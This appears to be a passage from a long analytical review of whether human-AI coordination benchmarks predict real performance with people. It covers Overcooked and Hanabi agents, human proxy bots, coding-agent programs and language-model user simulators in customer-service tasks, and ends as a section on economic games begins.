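| FCP | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Forced Coordination, the correlation between a team's points and its useful handovers was 0.81. In Counter Circuit it was 0.19, so handovers accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores. COLE's teams scored more than three times as many points there as FCP's teams, but made about half a handover per soup, compared with almost 0.9 for FCP's. Scores were also a poor guide to handovers when agents played with copies of themselves. In Counter Circuit, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE made 10.2 useful handovers and HSP made 1.8.

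The correlation of 0.81 mostly reflects the floor plan, which largely guarantees that teams with more soups have more handovers. Each soup needs three onions and a dish, and in Forced Coordination all four have to cross the counter. Dividing the handovers in the table by the number of soups gives almost exactly four for every agent. The correlation is therefore mostly a check that the measure counts what it should, and it doesn't show that the better agents were more attentive to their partners.

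The measure behind the low correlation in Counter Circuit counts only objects that pass from one player to the other, so two cooks who stay out of each other's way and look after separate pots would get a zero, even though they may be coordinating very well. The count of ignored attempts is probably too high, because a player who puts an onion down just to free their hands seems to have attempted to cooperate. With only one kitchen of each type, the difference between 0.81 and 0.19 could also partly reflect other differences between the floor plans, such as size.

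Even so, the agents missed some obvious offers. In another test, Biswas and colleagues paired them in Counter Circuit with a simple program that kept putting onions on the central counter. COLE ignored 89% of these onions and made 0.6 useful handovers, where a cooperative partner would have made 4.4. HSP and FCP ignored all of them and scored zero. Both could have cooked alone, so a lack of cooperation can't fully explain their scores. A counter full of onions may have been the kind of unfamiliar state that makes agents freeze.

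Whether a high score shows coordination therefore depends heavily on the kitchen. Players can do well in Forced Coordination only by supplying each other, but in Counter Circuit a high score may show little more than that someone cooked quickly. Many papers report an average over all five kitchens, which combines these two kinds of score.

### Whether users need anything besides the score

One could reply that people want soup, so a team that serves more of it is better, however it divides the work. Biswas and colleagues' own results give this some support. When they gave agents extra reward in training for useful handovers, the agents made more of them but scored about the same. If the extra handovers produced no extra soup, it isn't obvious why a user should want them.

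The reply works well for someone who cares only about the team's output and will use the agent for the same task with similar partners. It is a much weaker defence of using games to predict deployment, because a score earned by fast cooking carries over only to tasks where speed also helps. A team score can also make a poor agent look good if its human partner worked harder to compensate.

The reply also depends on people judging a partner by the score, which they sometimes do. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) had 59 people compare two Overcooked agents, one trained by ordinary self-play and one that had practiced a wider range of behaviour. The second scored higher in four of the five kitchens, and most people preferred it in those four.

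The link is weaker in Hanabi. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) studied 241 people and found that the team's final score only weakly predicted which agents they liked. Better predictors were how varied an agent's actions were and how well it played with other AI agents. This is surprising because Hanabi players can barely communicate, so they have little besides the result to judge a partner by.

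People may reject the partner that gets the best result. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had people and an agent catch moving targets for a shared score. One version of the agent ignored the human's actions. When targets were scarce, this version produced the highest team score, but people chose it least often, in only 20% of its comparisons with other versions. They disliked having it take targets they were already going for, and preferred partners whose own score was closer to theirs. A more considerate version had a team score only very slightly lower, and people chose it 65% of the time.

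McDonald and Gonzalez ran a second experiment, in which 116 people each played some rounds where they could tell the agent which jobs to do and others where they couldn't. At the same score, people enjoyed working with the agent more and rated it as more effective if they could control it. They earned a bonus for every dish, but in three of the five kitchens they tended to give the agent one job and discourage it from the other, even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez think this made the agent easier to predict. Players also rated agents higher after better rounds, so the score still mattered to them, but some seem to have accepted a slightly lower score for a partner they could understand.

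## Whether artificial players can stand in for people

Most published scores in coordination games come from play with artificial partners. These scores predict how agents will do with people only if agents rank in the same order with artificial partners as with people. A few groups have tested the same agents with both kinds of partner, which allows a direct check, but they usually tested only a handful of agents.

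### A proxy built from sixteen games

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of online workers playing Overcooked for about 1,200 time steps. They discarded very poor games, roughly those in which the pair scored less than one person could have alone, which left 12 to 17 games per kitchen. Each imitator received 64 numbers describing the current situation, such as the position of the nearest onion, and learned to predict a person's next action. The researchers trained five imitators on each half of the recordings and picked one from each half by hand, choosing a slightly better player for the final test than for training.

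When paired with copies of themselves, most of these imitators scored about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

The researchers then compared three kinds of agent. The first learned by ordinary self-play. The second learned in a group of three, in which altered copies of the best agent regularly replaced the worst. The third practiced with the training imitator. When paired with the test proxy, the first two struggled to match even a plain imitator in the same role, while the third did far better.

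Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent that had practiced with an imitator did better than both others in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Carroll and colleagues tested whether the three kinds differed overall by calculating an F value, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. It was 6.49, with 2 and 224 degrees of freedom. If the agents were equally good, a value that high would occur in only about two in a thousand studies. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater, because the calculation appears to treat every game as separate evidence even though each person played several.

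The result also depends on which games are included. The researchers removed 41 games before the analysis. In some, the player did nothing. In many others, people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, and the researchers suspect these players were trying to find out what would break it, since they knew their partner was an AI. With the uncooperative games included, the best agent's lead over self-play was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). A proxy that learned from games between people is unlikely to watch or obstruct the agent like this, because people have little reason to test a human partner this way.

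### Why the gap was smaller with people

Carroll and colleagues guess that the gap between the agents was smaller with people than with the proxy because people can adapt to an agent. The proxy chooses each move from the current situation alone, so it can't learn about its partner during a game. In Cramped Room, self-play agents kept trying to deliver soup by one route even when the other player was blocking it. People worked this out and moved. In Coordination Ring, the agents kept bumping into people until the people gave way. People's ability to adapt helps inflexible agents most, since an agent that already fits in with people leaves them less to work out.

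The guess is plausible, but the study didn't test it, and at least two other things could have narrowed the gap. The best agent had trained with an imitator built from the other half of the same recordings, and the researchers think the two imitators were probably more like each other than like a real person. That gave the agent an advantage in the simulated test that it didn't have with people. The researchers also improved their training settings after the study with people and reran only the simulations, so the proxy and the people were paired with slightly different agents.

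Two artificial players can also get stuck where a person would quickly try something else. In two kitchens, Carroll and colleagues tested a program that planned its moves by predicting what its partner would do. It did well when it used an exact copy of the proxy to make its predictions, and much worse when it used the other imitator. In these trials each player always made the same choice in the same situation, so the pair often repeated a few useless moves until the game ended.

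If people adapt as the researchers suspect, proxies exaggerate how much an agent's stubbornness lowers the score. That matters little when a flexible agent and a stubborn one cook equally well. But a proxy could rank the flexible agent above a stubborn one that cooks much faster, even though people would soon learn to work around the faster agent and score more with it.

### Two studies in which the same method won

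More recently, Zhang and colleagues proposed cross-environment co-play, which first trains a group of agents in many computer-generated kitchens and then trains a final agent to work with all of them. They compared it with five other methods in a study with 73 people. Each person played one game with each method's agent, in random order, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new method came first in all three kinds of test, which were cross-play, play with human proxies and play with people, even though its agents had never trained in the standard kitchens.

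This is good evidence that a proxy can identify the best method, although the proxies were simple. Zhang and colleagues built them from the recordings made in 2019, and the one used for testing had learned from only five games per kitchen, or three in Forced Coordination. It is harder to tell whether the other methods ranked in the same order with proxies as with people, because the paper shows their average scores only as bars in a chart, and the averages cover five kitchens for artificial partners but two for people.

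The study also offers some evidence that artificial partners and people play alike. In training, the new agent learned to predict the next state of the game, which requires predicting its partner's next move. It had practiced only with artificial partners, but it predicted people's movements better than chance. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell from the agent's internal activity whether its partner was an early, middle or late version of another agent. When they applied the classifier to games with people, the players it classed as "late" reported the most experience with Overcooked on average. Both results are encouraging, but an agent could beat chance at predicting movements just by learning that players carrying an onion tend to walk towards a pot.

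Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*. Their method penalizes practice partners for going near certain states of the game, such as standing in a particular spot. The partners have to find detours, so the main agent learns to work with partners that take many different routes. Forty people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven methods in each of five kitchens, without knowing which method they were playing with. State blocking came first in every kitchen, both with proxies and with people. In cross-play it came first in four kitchens, and in the fifth, Asymmetric Advantages, it scored 493 points, practically level with ordinary self-play's 499. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery, and people gave it the highest ratings for coordination.

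The ranking below first place is much less consistent. The paper's chart of scores with people has no numbers, but Kang and colleagues give the average number of deliveries per game for six of the methods. The table compares these averages with the methods' average cross-play scores across all five kitchens.

| Method | Cross-play points | Deliveries in human–AI games |
|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 279 | 2.9 |
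| FCP | 224 | 1.4 |
| Ordinary self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
| MEP | 108 | 2.1 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.03. Without state blocking, it is −0.72, because the two worst methods in cross-play made more deliveries than the three above them.

Those figures are partly an effect of averaging, because scores in Asymmetric Advantages were high enough to dominate the cross-play column. Ordinary self-play scored 499 points there, and MEP scored 64. Dividing each score by what self-play agents scored with their own copies in the same kitchen gives the kitchens equal weight and raises the correlation to 0.52, or to 0.15 without state blocking. The delivery counts may also include games with proxies, since Kang and colleagues use "human–AI" for those as well as for games with people. Even if they do, that would not strengthen the case that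 cross-play gets the whole ranking right.

Both papers propose the method that won. A method that did well with artificial partners and then failed with people would make a weaker paper, so tests with artificial partners and tests with people probably have the same winner more often in published studies than in all studies. The state-blocking result is still impressive, because the researchers adjusted the method for each kitchen using cross-play scores, and the advantage carried over to people. A large lead with artificial partners seems a fairly good sign that a method will also do well with people, though the order of the methods behind the leader may mean very little.

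### Four agents with proxies and with people

Biswas and colleagues, whose study of useful handovers used four published agents, tested them with human proxies as well as with students. They don't compare the two rankings, but their tables make it possible. These are the average points per game:

| Agent | Counter Circuit: proxy | Counter Circuit: people | Forced Coordination: proxy | Forced Coordination: people |
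|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 100 | 76 | 200 | 57 |
| MEP | 140 | 50 | 180 | 44 |
| HSP | 160 | 41 | 180 | 61 |
| FCP | 100 | 23 | 120 | 35 |

In the Counter Circuit layout, the rank correlation between how AI partners did with the proxy and how they did with people is −0.11. COLE ranked first with people but tied for last when paired with the proxy. In Forced Coordination the correlation is 0.63, and FCP ranked last with both.

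Four agents are too few to prove much, and the difference between the two kitchens could easily be luck. Randomly shuffling the four human scores in Forced Coordination would produce a correlation of 0.63 or more a quarter of the time.

The scores with people are averages over all games, but the proxy scores may come from single games or from the best of several. The proxy scores are all multiples of 20, the value of one soup, and averages over many games would rarely all come out that way. Most of the scores with people are not round numbers, and the handover counts in the same table as the proxy scores include fractions. Biswas and colleagues separately list the top-performing human team for each agent, and comparing the proxy scores with those teams' scores instead makes both correlations exactly zero. The paper's text also calls MEP's 140 the highest proxy score in Counter Circuit, although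 the table gives HSP 160. If the text is right and HSP scored between 100 and 140, the correlation there becomes 0.11.

Proxy scores were also a poor guide to how much teams with people would score, since teams with the proxy scored between 1.3 and 4.4 times as much. Nearly two-thirds of the students had never played Overcooked, which may partly explain the gap. In the 2019 study, however, self-play agents did better with people than with the proxy. Researchers therefore can't correct proxy scores by assuming that a proxy is always an easier partner than a person or always a harder one.

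### Programs written by coding agents

The record cross-play scores of Chirra and colleagues came from programs written by coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run code. Each agent received the rules of a game, a template, and a way to test its program in games with copies of itself. It had no internet access and could not read the game's source code. Its instructions warned it not to rely on private conventions. The researchers ran each model six times in separate workspaces, with differently worded instructions, and then ran 1,024 games for every pairing. The finished programs played these games without the language models, each using only what one player could see and remember.

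In the six kitchens of OvercookedV2, the best coding agent averaged between 137 and 218 points in cross-play, while the best older method in each kitchen averaged between 7 and 112. The agents' programs also did well in Yokai, a cooperative game in which players can learn from how a partner moves face-down cards. With nine cards and imperfect memory, programs from Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.9 points in cross-play and those from GPT-6 Astra averaged 6.5. The one older type of method tested in that version scored about zero. Pairs of people in an earlier study averaged 5.7 over 25 games.

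Programs from different companies' models also worked well together, and the pairing of GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 was the strongest. Memorized solutions probably don't explain the results. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about the benchmark, it could not name any of the six kitchens. The researchers also designed two new kitchens. In cross-play, programs from four models averaged 45 to 69 points in the first, compared with 31 for ordinary self-play, and 59 to 77 in the second, compared with 36.

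### Two human-like bots that disagree

Chirra and colleagues also tested their Hanabi programs with two kinds of bot meant to resemble human players, so we can check whether the two kinds give similar results.

The first kind is the human proxies of Dizdarević and colleagues. The two-player bots learned from 101,096 recorded games, all between people who followed a set of shared strategies called the H-group conventions. Pure imitators often failed in unfamiliar situations. With copies of themselves, the two imitators lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of games. In the self-play stage that followed, the researchers trained them to minimize

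(1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × distance from the imitator,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and sets how closely the bot must keep to human habits. After this, the two bots lost all their lives in 0.1% of games or fewer.

To check that the bots still played like people, Dizdarević and colleagues had them predict moves in human games they had not trained on. Both got 63% right, 3 and 8 percentage points below the imitators they came from. When they could give a hint, the two bots did so on 45% and 48% of turns, and people on 47%. These are good signs, but they come from situations that human players or the bots themselves created. An AI partner with strange habits creates different situations, and the bots might not react to those as people would. The researchers did not test the bots with live players, a step they call the "ultimate validation".

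Members of the Hanabi community wrote the other kind of bot, Will-Hanabi. Chirra and colleagues set it to follow the first level of the H-group conventions. The table shows average scores out of 25 for the eight main agents that received no instructions about conventions. Off-belief learning is a training method that discourages agents from inventing private codes.

| Agent | Cross-play with the same method | Bots trained on human games | Convention-following bot |
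|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with extra randomness | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.74 | 15.53 | 7.42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.35 | 18.60 | 12.38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |

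Claude Fable 5.1 and level 4 of off-belief learning score almost the same with the bots trained on human games, at 19.34 and 19.70. With the convention-following bot, Claude scores 14.87 and off-belief learning scores 5.19. A researcher could therefore judge the two agents equally good with people or judge off-belief learning nearly useless, depending on which kind of bot they used. Both kinds are reasonable stand-ins for human players, and only a study of real players could show which ranking better matches results with people. The answer may also differ between people, since a beginner who sticks to a few written rules plays differently from an expert who mixes many strategies.

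The rankings from the two kinds of bot agree moderately across the whole list, with a rank correlation of 0.62. Cross-play is a much worse guide to either ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.05 for the bots trained on human games and −0.10 for the convention-following bot. Self-play with extra randomness has the best cross-play score but comes last with one kind of bot and second to last with the other. Adding three weaker language models that Chirra and colleagues also tested raises the correlation between cross-play and the bots trained on human games from −0.05 to 0.45. This happens because the weaker models do fairly badly in both settings, and cross-play still ranks the strongest agents no better.

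Part of the language models' advantage with the convention-following bot may come from what they have read. Four of the models earned between 83% and 89% of the available points on a quiz about the H-group conventions, so even a model without instructions knew a good deal about how people play. Agents that learned only by playing had no such knowledge. When Claude Fable 5.1 was also given the written conventions, its score with the convention-following bot rose from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. The written conventions did not noticeably help with the other stand-ins for people, the bots trained on human games, where its score went from 19.34 to 18.17, a drop small enough to be chance.

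### What a solved benchmark shows

In OvercookedV2 and Yokai, newer general-purpose language models have written programs that cooperate with independently written partners, and some of these programs settle on a shared code during the game. Researchers had expected this progress to require new training algorithms, and Hayler and colleagues had found that programs written by an earlier generation of language models coordinated badly even in simple tasks. The new results show that a general inability to coordinate with unfamiliar partners is not what stops AI from working well with people.

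The results are much weaker evidence about human partners, because no people played with the programs. Chirra and colleagues also note that the language models may coordinate partly because they learned similar things in training. This could help them work with people, who also rely on common knowledge, but the models may also share habits that people don't have. Cross-play between their programs can't show whether the models coordinate through knowledge they share with people or through habits they share only with each other. Beating the average score of human pairs in Yokai doesn't show that a program would work well with people either, because it could be better than they are at the game and still be a confusing partner.

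A solved benchmark is also less useful for choosing between agents. In the simple Grounded Coordination kitchen, the four strongest models averaged 129, 130, 134 and 137 points in cross-play. Tests with artificial partners may usually identify the best agent when one is clearly ahead, but these scores are too close to show a clear winner.

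## Language models playing the user

The human proxies in Overcooked and Hanabi only have to choose moves. An assistant that handles refunds or helps write a letter needs a partner that can talk, so researchers test it with a user simulator, a language model prompted or trained to play the person the assistant is serving. These tasks are much closer to work than Overcooked is. Several groups have also run these tests with people in place of the simulator, so the two sets of results can be compared.

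### A customer, an agent and a database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop, with 115 tasks, and an airline, with 50. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a policy document and tools for looking up and changing records. Neither can finish a task alone, because the customer knows what needs doing but only the agent can do it.

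In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. According to her instruction she is in debt, sad and "very brief". When the conversation ends, a program checks the result:

reward = r_action × r_output.

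Here r_action is 1 if the final database is exactly right, which for this task means the agent returned the bottle and changed nothing else. The other term, r_output, is 1 if the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. An agent that returns the bottle but omits one of the amounts scores zero.

The check only works if each task has a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues tested each instruction with a GPT-4 agent and rewrote it until they could find no ambiguity. This makes scoring fast and objective, but real customers are often ambiguous, and much of the job is working out what they mean. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that the simulated customer sometimes accepts a suggestion without checking it, though they note that real customers do this too.

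The simulated customer words its requests differently each time, so the same agent can pass a task once and fail it later. Yao and colleagues measure this consistency by estimating the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. If it succeeded in c of n trials, the estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. An agent that passed 6 of 8 trials has a 75% success rate, but its estimated chance of passing twice in a row is 15/28, or 54%.

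### How simulated customers differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers. Three separate groups covered all 165 tasks, which produced 495 conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent, and compared four kinds of behaviour:

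- Communication style includes politeness and the length of messages. GPT-4o wrote three words or fewer in 1% of its messages, while people did so in 29%.
- Information pattern is how much customers reveal and how early they reveal it.
- Clarification covers questions, doubt and certainty. GPT-4o sounded unsure in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people.
- Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan. GPT-4o changed its plan in 19.1% of messages and people in 8.4%.

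One task involved returning an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later had trouble saying which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. When GPT-4o played the customer, it gave the same details in full sentences and thanked the agent, and the conversation took three turns.

To turn such differences into scores, Zhou and colleagues used the Sørensen–Dice coefficient. If M is the simulator's value on some measure and H is the human value,

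Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

If a simulator is polite in 20% of its messages and people are polite in 40%, the score is 100 × 40/60, or 66.7. The score depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so 1% against 2% also gives 66.7. A small difference in something rare can therefore lower the score as much as a large difference in something common. The score for each kind of behaviour is the average of the scores for its measures.

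Two other scores complete the User-Sim Index. One concerns outcomes. The researchers sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty, found the gap in each band between the agent's success rate with the simulator and with people, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. They call this average the expected calibration error, or ECE. The other score concerns opinions. People filled in a survey after each conversation, language models filled in the same survey, and the mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between their answers on a scale from 0 to 1. If D1 to D4 are the four behaviour scores,

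User-Sim Index = ⅙ [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100(1 − ECE) + 100(1 − MAE)].

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
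| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 59.2 |

The score for people comes from comparing the three human groups with one another, so it is a realistic maximum. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best of the 31 models. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers, and neither were the four models trained specially for simulation or human-like behaviour, such as UserLM-8B. All 31 are now fairly old, but those results give little reason to assume that newer models are automatically better.

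The index combines very important behaviors with some that may not matter. For example, a simulator loses points for using too many dashes, which probably doesn't affect the agent. The measures also rely on matching words and patterns. To measure error reaction, the researchers counted expressions of annoyance anywhere in the conversation, without checking that the agent had just made a mistake.

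The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators put agents in an "easy mode", because they volunteer information and keep cooperating when the agent makes mistakes. The agent succeeded less often with the four specially trained models than with people, which they attribute to trouble following the instructions, not to greater realism.

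The human conversations may have been more orderly than those a shop has with its customers, because the researchers kept only the ones that a GPT-5 judge considered responsible role-play.

### What the database check misses

The automatic reward was only weakly related to the customers' judgments. Customers judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that earned no reward, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that earned it. The association between reward and judgment was 0.168 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall performance were almost the same whether or not the agent got the reward.

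Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward fails to capture what users care about. It probably does fail to capture how pleasant the conversation was, but customers may be wrong about whether the task succeeded. A customer who hears that a refund is on its way will usually believe it, even if the agent entered the wrong item.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) found evidence for this second explanation. Three people read 150 conversations from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and rated how satisfied the customer would be. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed the customer's task, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so the ratings did not distinguish successes from failures. These raters only read conversations with simulated customers, but the pattern was similar in a set of tutoring sessions that the students themselves rated. Of the sessions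 rated at least 8 out of 10, 38.7% ended with a wrong answer.

A game like Overcooked avoids this difficulty because both players can see the soup being served. In deployment, a company could rank its agents by completed tasks or by satisfied customers and get two different rankings. A survey taken right after the conversation also can't record how customers feel later if the refund doesn't arrive.

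### Errors in both directions

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on the shop tasks, at first changing only the model that played the customer. Across all 115 tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This difference of almost 9 percentage points could easily reverse the ranking of two agents on a leaderboard if their developers used different simulators. The newer model may be better at playing the customer, or it may have seen the tasks in training.

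Seshadri and colleagues then recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. Each did four tasks from a set of 18. The researchers chose the set by having GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times per task, then taking three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. They removed names and personality cues from the instructions so that people would behave naturally.

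With American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed with the simulator, but in only 39.0% of the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator. The simulator therefore made hard tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that most simulators inflate success.

The two results are more consistent than they seem. Zhou and colleagues report the average inflation over all tasks, and the simulator in the other study was also too easy on average. The researchers chose the 18 tasks in a way that made the success rate with the simulator 50.0%, and the rate with Americans was 45.2%.

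The method also explains part of the underestimate on the hardest tasks. When the agent fails every run with the simulator, its success rate with people can only be the same or higher, so any error is an underestimate. Some of those failures were probably also bad luck. An agent that solves a task 30% of the time with the simulator has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing five times in a row. When Seshadri and colleagues asked the simulator to be less polite and ran the tasks again, 11 of the 18 moved to a different level of difficulty.

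Luck doesn't explain everything, since the result for the 60% tasks was below even the human average. With only three tasks per level, it's hard to say much more. The simulators also make mistakes of their own. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulators and 45 with people, and blamed the customer alone for 40.0% and 62.2% of the failures, respectively. A developer who studied only simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's errors and too little on helping confused customers.

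Results also varied between groups of people. Seshadri and colleagues compared white Americans who said they mostly speak Standard American English with Black Americans who said they mostly speak African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with the white participants and 39.4% with the Black participants. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the older Black group had only 22 people. The average gap between simulated and human success was also wider for Black participants, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7. The researchers adjusted for education, experience with AI and task difficulty, but they can't separate the effects of race and dialect because they recruited by both together. Differences between young participants from different countries were too small to rule out chance.

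### Medical advice

The gap can be much wider when people don't know which facts matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied this in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), which *Nature Medicine* later published. Members of the British public read a description of a medical problem and had to say what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult a chatbot, and a control group could use whatever they normally would at home.

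Given the full description, the language models named a relevant condition more than nine times in ten. People who consulted the same models did so only about a third of the time, no better than the control group. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures. People often left out symptoms that the models needed. Zhou and colleagues measured the same difference in how people share information among shop customers, where the consequences were less serious.

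### Whether simulators put agents in the right order

None of these gaps proves that simulators rank agents wrongly, since they could inflate every agent's success rate equally. The ranking would change if, for example, a cooperative customer helped weak agents more than strong ones. The two τ-bench studies can't show whether the ranking changes, because each paired its human participants with a single agent.

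In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) compared nine language models as assistants. They paid 107 online workers to use them, either as students solving a mathematics problem or as writers producing an email, blog post or story. The workers chose their own problem or topic and rated the assistant out of 10. GPT-4o then played each worker in a new conversation with the same assistant, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the assistant. The table shows the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings of the nine assistants.

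| What the simulator knew about the user | Tutoring | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| The task and how the user interacts | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| A full profile of the user | 0.93 | 0.37 |

The simulators put the assistants in nearly the right order in tutoring (a correlation of 0.88) but not in writing (0.37). With only nine assistants, both correlations are imprecise. Fisher's transformation gives an interval of about 0.53 to 0.98 for tutoring and −0.39 to 0.83 for writing. An obvious reason for the difference, though, is that people gave seven of the nine assistants between 8.45 and 8.82 in the writing task, so there was hardly any order to recover.

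Bodhwani and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared 25 agent versions. A language model's ratings agreed almost perfectly with the database check across all 25 (0.94), but when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 points, the worse one got the higher rating 31% of the time. Both measures came from conversations with simulated customers, so the comparison tests the ratings, not the simulated customers.

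In SimulatorArena, the simulator with a profile wrote messages that were harder to tell from a person's, and it did better when Dou and colleagues compared ratings in 27 smaller categories, such as one assistant on one level of difficulty. But in tutoring, the simulator without a profile ranked the nine assistants at least as well, so a simulator can apparently rank tutors well without sounding like a person.

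In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) damaged a user simulator in ten ways to test whether existing measures would detect the faults. One damaged version favoured a particular agent by excusing its errors, and another approved broken work. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of the ten faults. Three other sets of measures each detected five or six, but none of the four detected the favouritism, which is the fault most likely to ruin a ranking of agents. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but the researchers had also chosen the faults.

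The same study comes closest to testing simulators against deployment. Its 351 sessions came from 348 people who were using agents to build things they wanted, such as web apps, games and automated workflows. A language model labelled each user's reactions with categories such as acceptance, correction and rejection, and the researchers ranked the agents by how favourable the reactions were. They then repeated the labelling and ranking with six simulators in place of the users. The one from SimulatorArena agreed best with the real users' ranking, while a different simulator behaved most like the users. The same model labelled the real and the simulated reactions, so any bias in its labels could make the rankings agree more than they should.

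There is evidence that simulators can rank agents in the same order as tests with people do, but the evidence is strong only for mathematics tutoring, where the assistants compared differed a lot. No one seems to have ranked several customer service agents with both simulators and people.

### Attempts at better simulators

Telling a simulator to act more like a person has had mixed results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. It became less polite and held back more information at the start, as intended, but it also expressed too much uncertainty, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. When Seshadri and colleagues told their simulator to limit its politeness, its results moved closer to those of Black American, Indian and Kenyan participants but further from those of white American and Nigerian participants.

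Training simulators may work better than prompting them. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that trained simulators gave ratings closer to human ones than prompted simulators did, for every size of model tested. The simulators rated conversations that people had already had with assistants, so the test doesn't show whether they would hold a realistic conversation themselves. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) uses a stricter test. Its simulator learns a description of a user from a completed conversation and then attempts the same task. The researchers compare how often the simulated and human users succeed and, when both fail, whether the agent, the user or the environment was to blame.

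Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

### Role-players are stand-ins too

The people in the τ-bench studies were paid to play customers, which probably made some things harder for them. They had to keep checking written instructions for what to ask for, and could fail the task by misreading them, whereas real customers already know what they want. Some of the 62.2% of failures that Seshadri and colleagues attributed to people may be mistakes of this kind.

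Role-players have an easier task in other ways, because their instructions specify what they want and what they would accept instead, while real customers may not have decided. Role-players also lose nothing if the agent cancels the wrong order, so they have less reason to check its work or get angry. The 63.6% success rate is therefore not an estimate of how often the agent would satisfy real customers, which could be higher or lower. Even a simulator that matched these participants perfectly would be imitating paid role-players rather than real customers.

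## Whether people behave in economic games as they do outside them

Tests with human players avoid the faults of artificial partners, but using them to predict deployment still relies on the third premise, that people behave in the game as they do outside it. Experimental economists worry about the same premise in their own work. They pay people to play simple games and hope to learn how people behave in "the field", meaning shops, farms, offices and anywhere else people act for their own reasons.

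Most of the economists' debate concerns games in which a player can help others only by accepting a lower payoff. In Overcooked, both cooks gain from every soup, so the economists' findings don't transfer to it directly.

### Four games about sharing money

In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) had volunteers in London play the four games that economists use most. Each volunteer played each game with a different stranger, whose identity they never learned.

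| Game | Rules | What players did |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | One player divides £10 with another, who has to accept | 37% gave nothing and 25% gave half |
| Ultimatum | One player proposes how to divide £10; if the other refuses, both get nothing | 3% offered nothing and 37% offered half; 14% of offers met a refusal |
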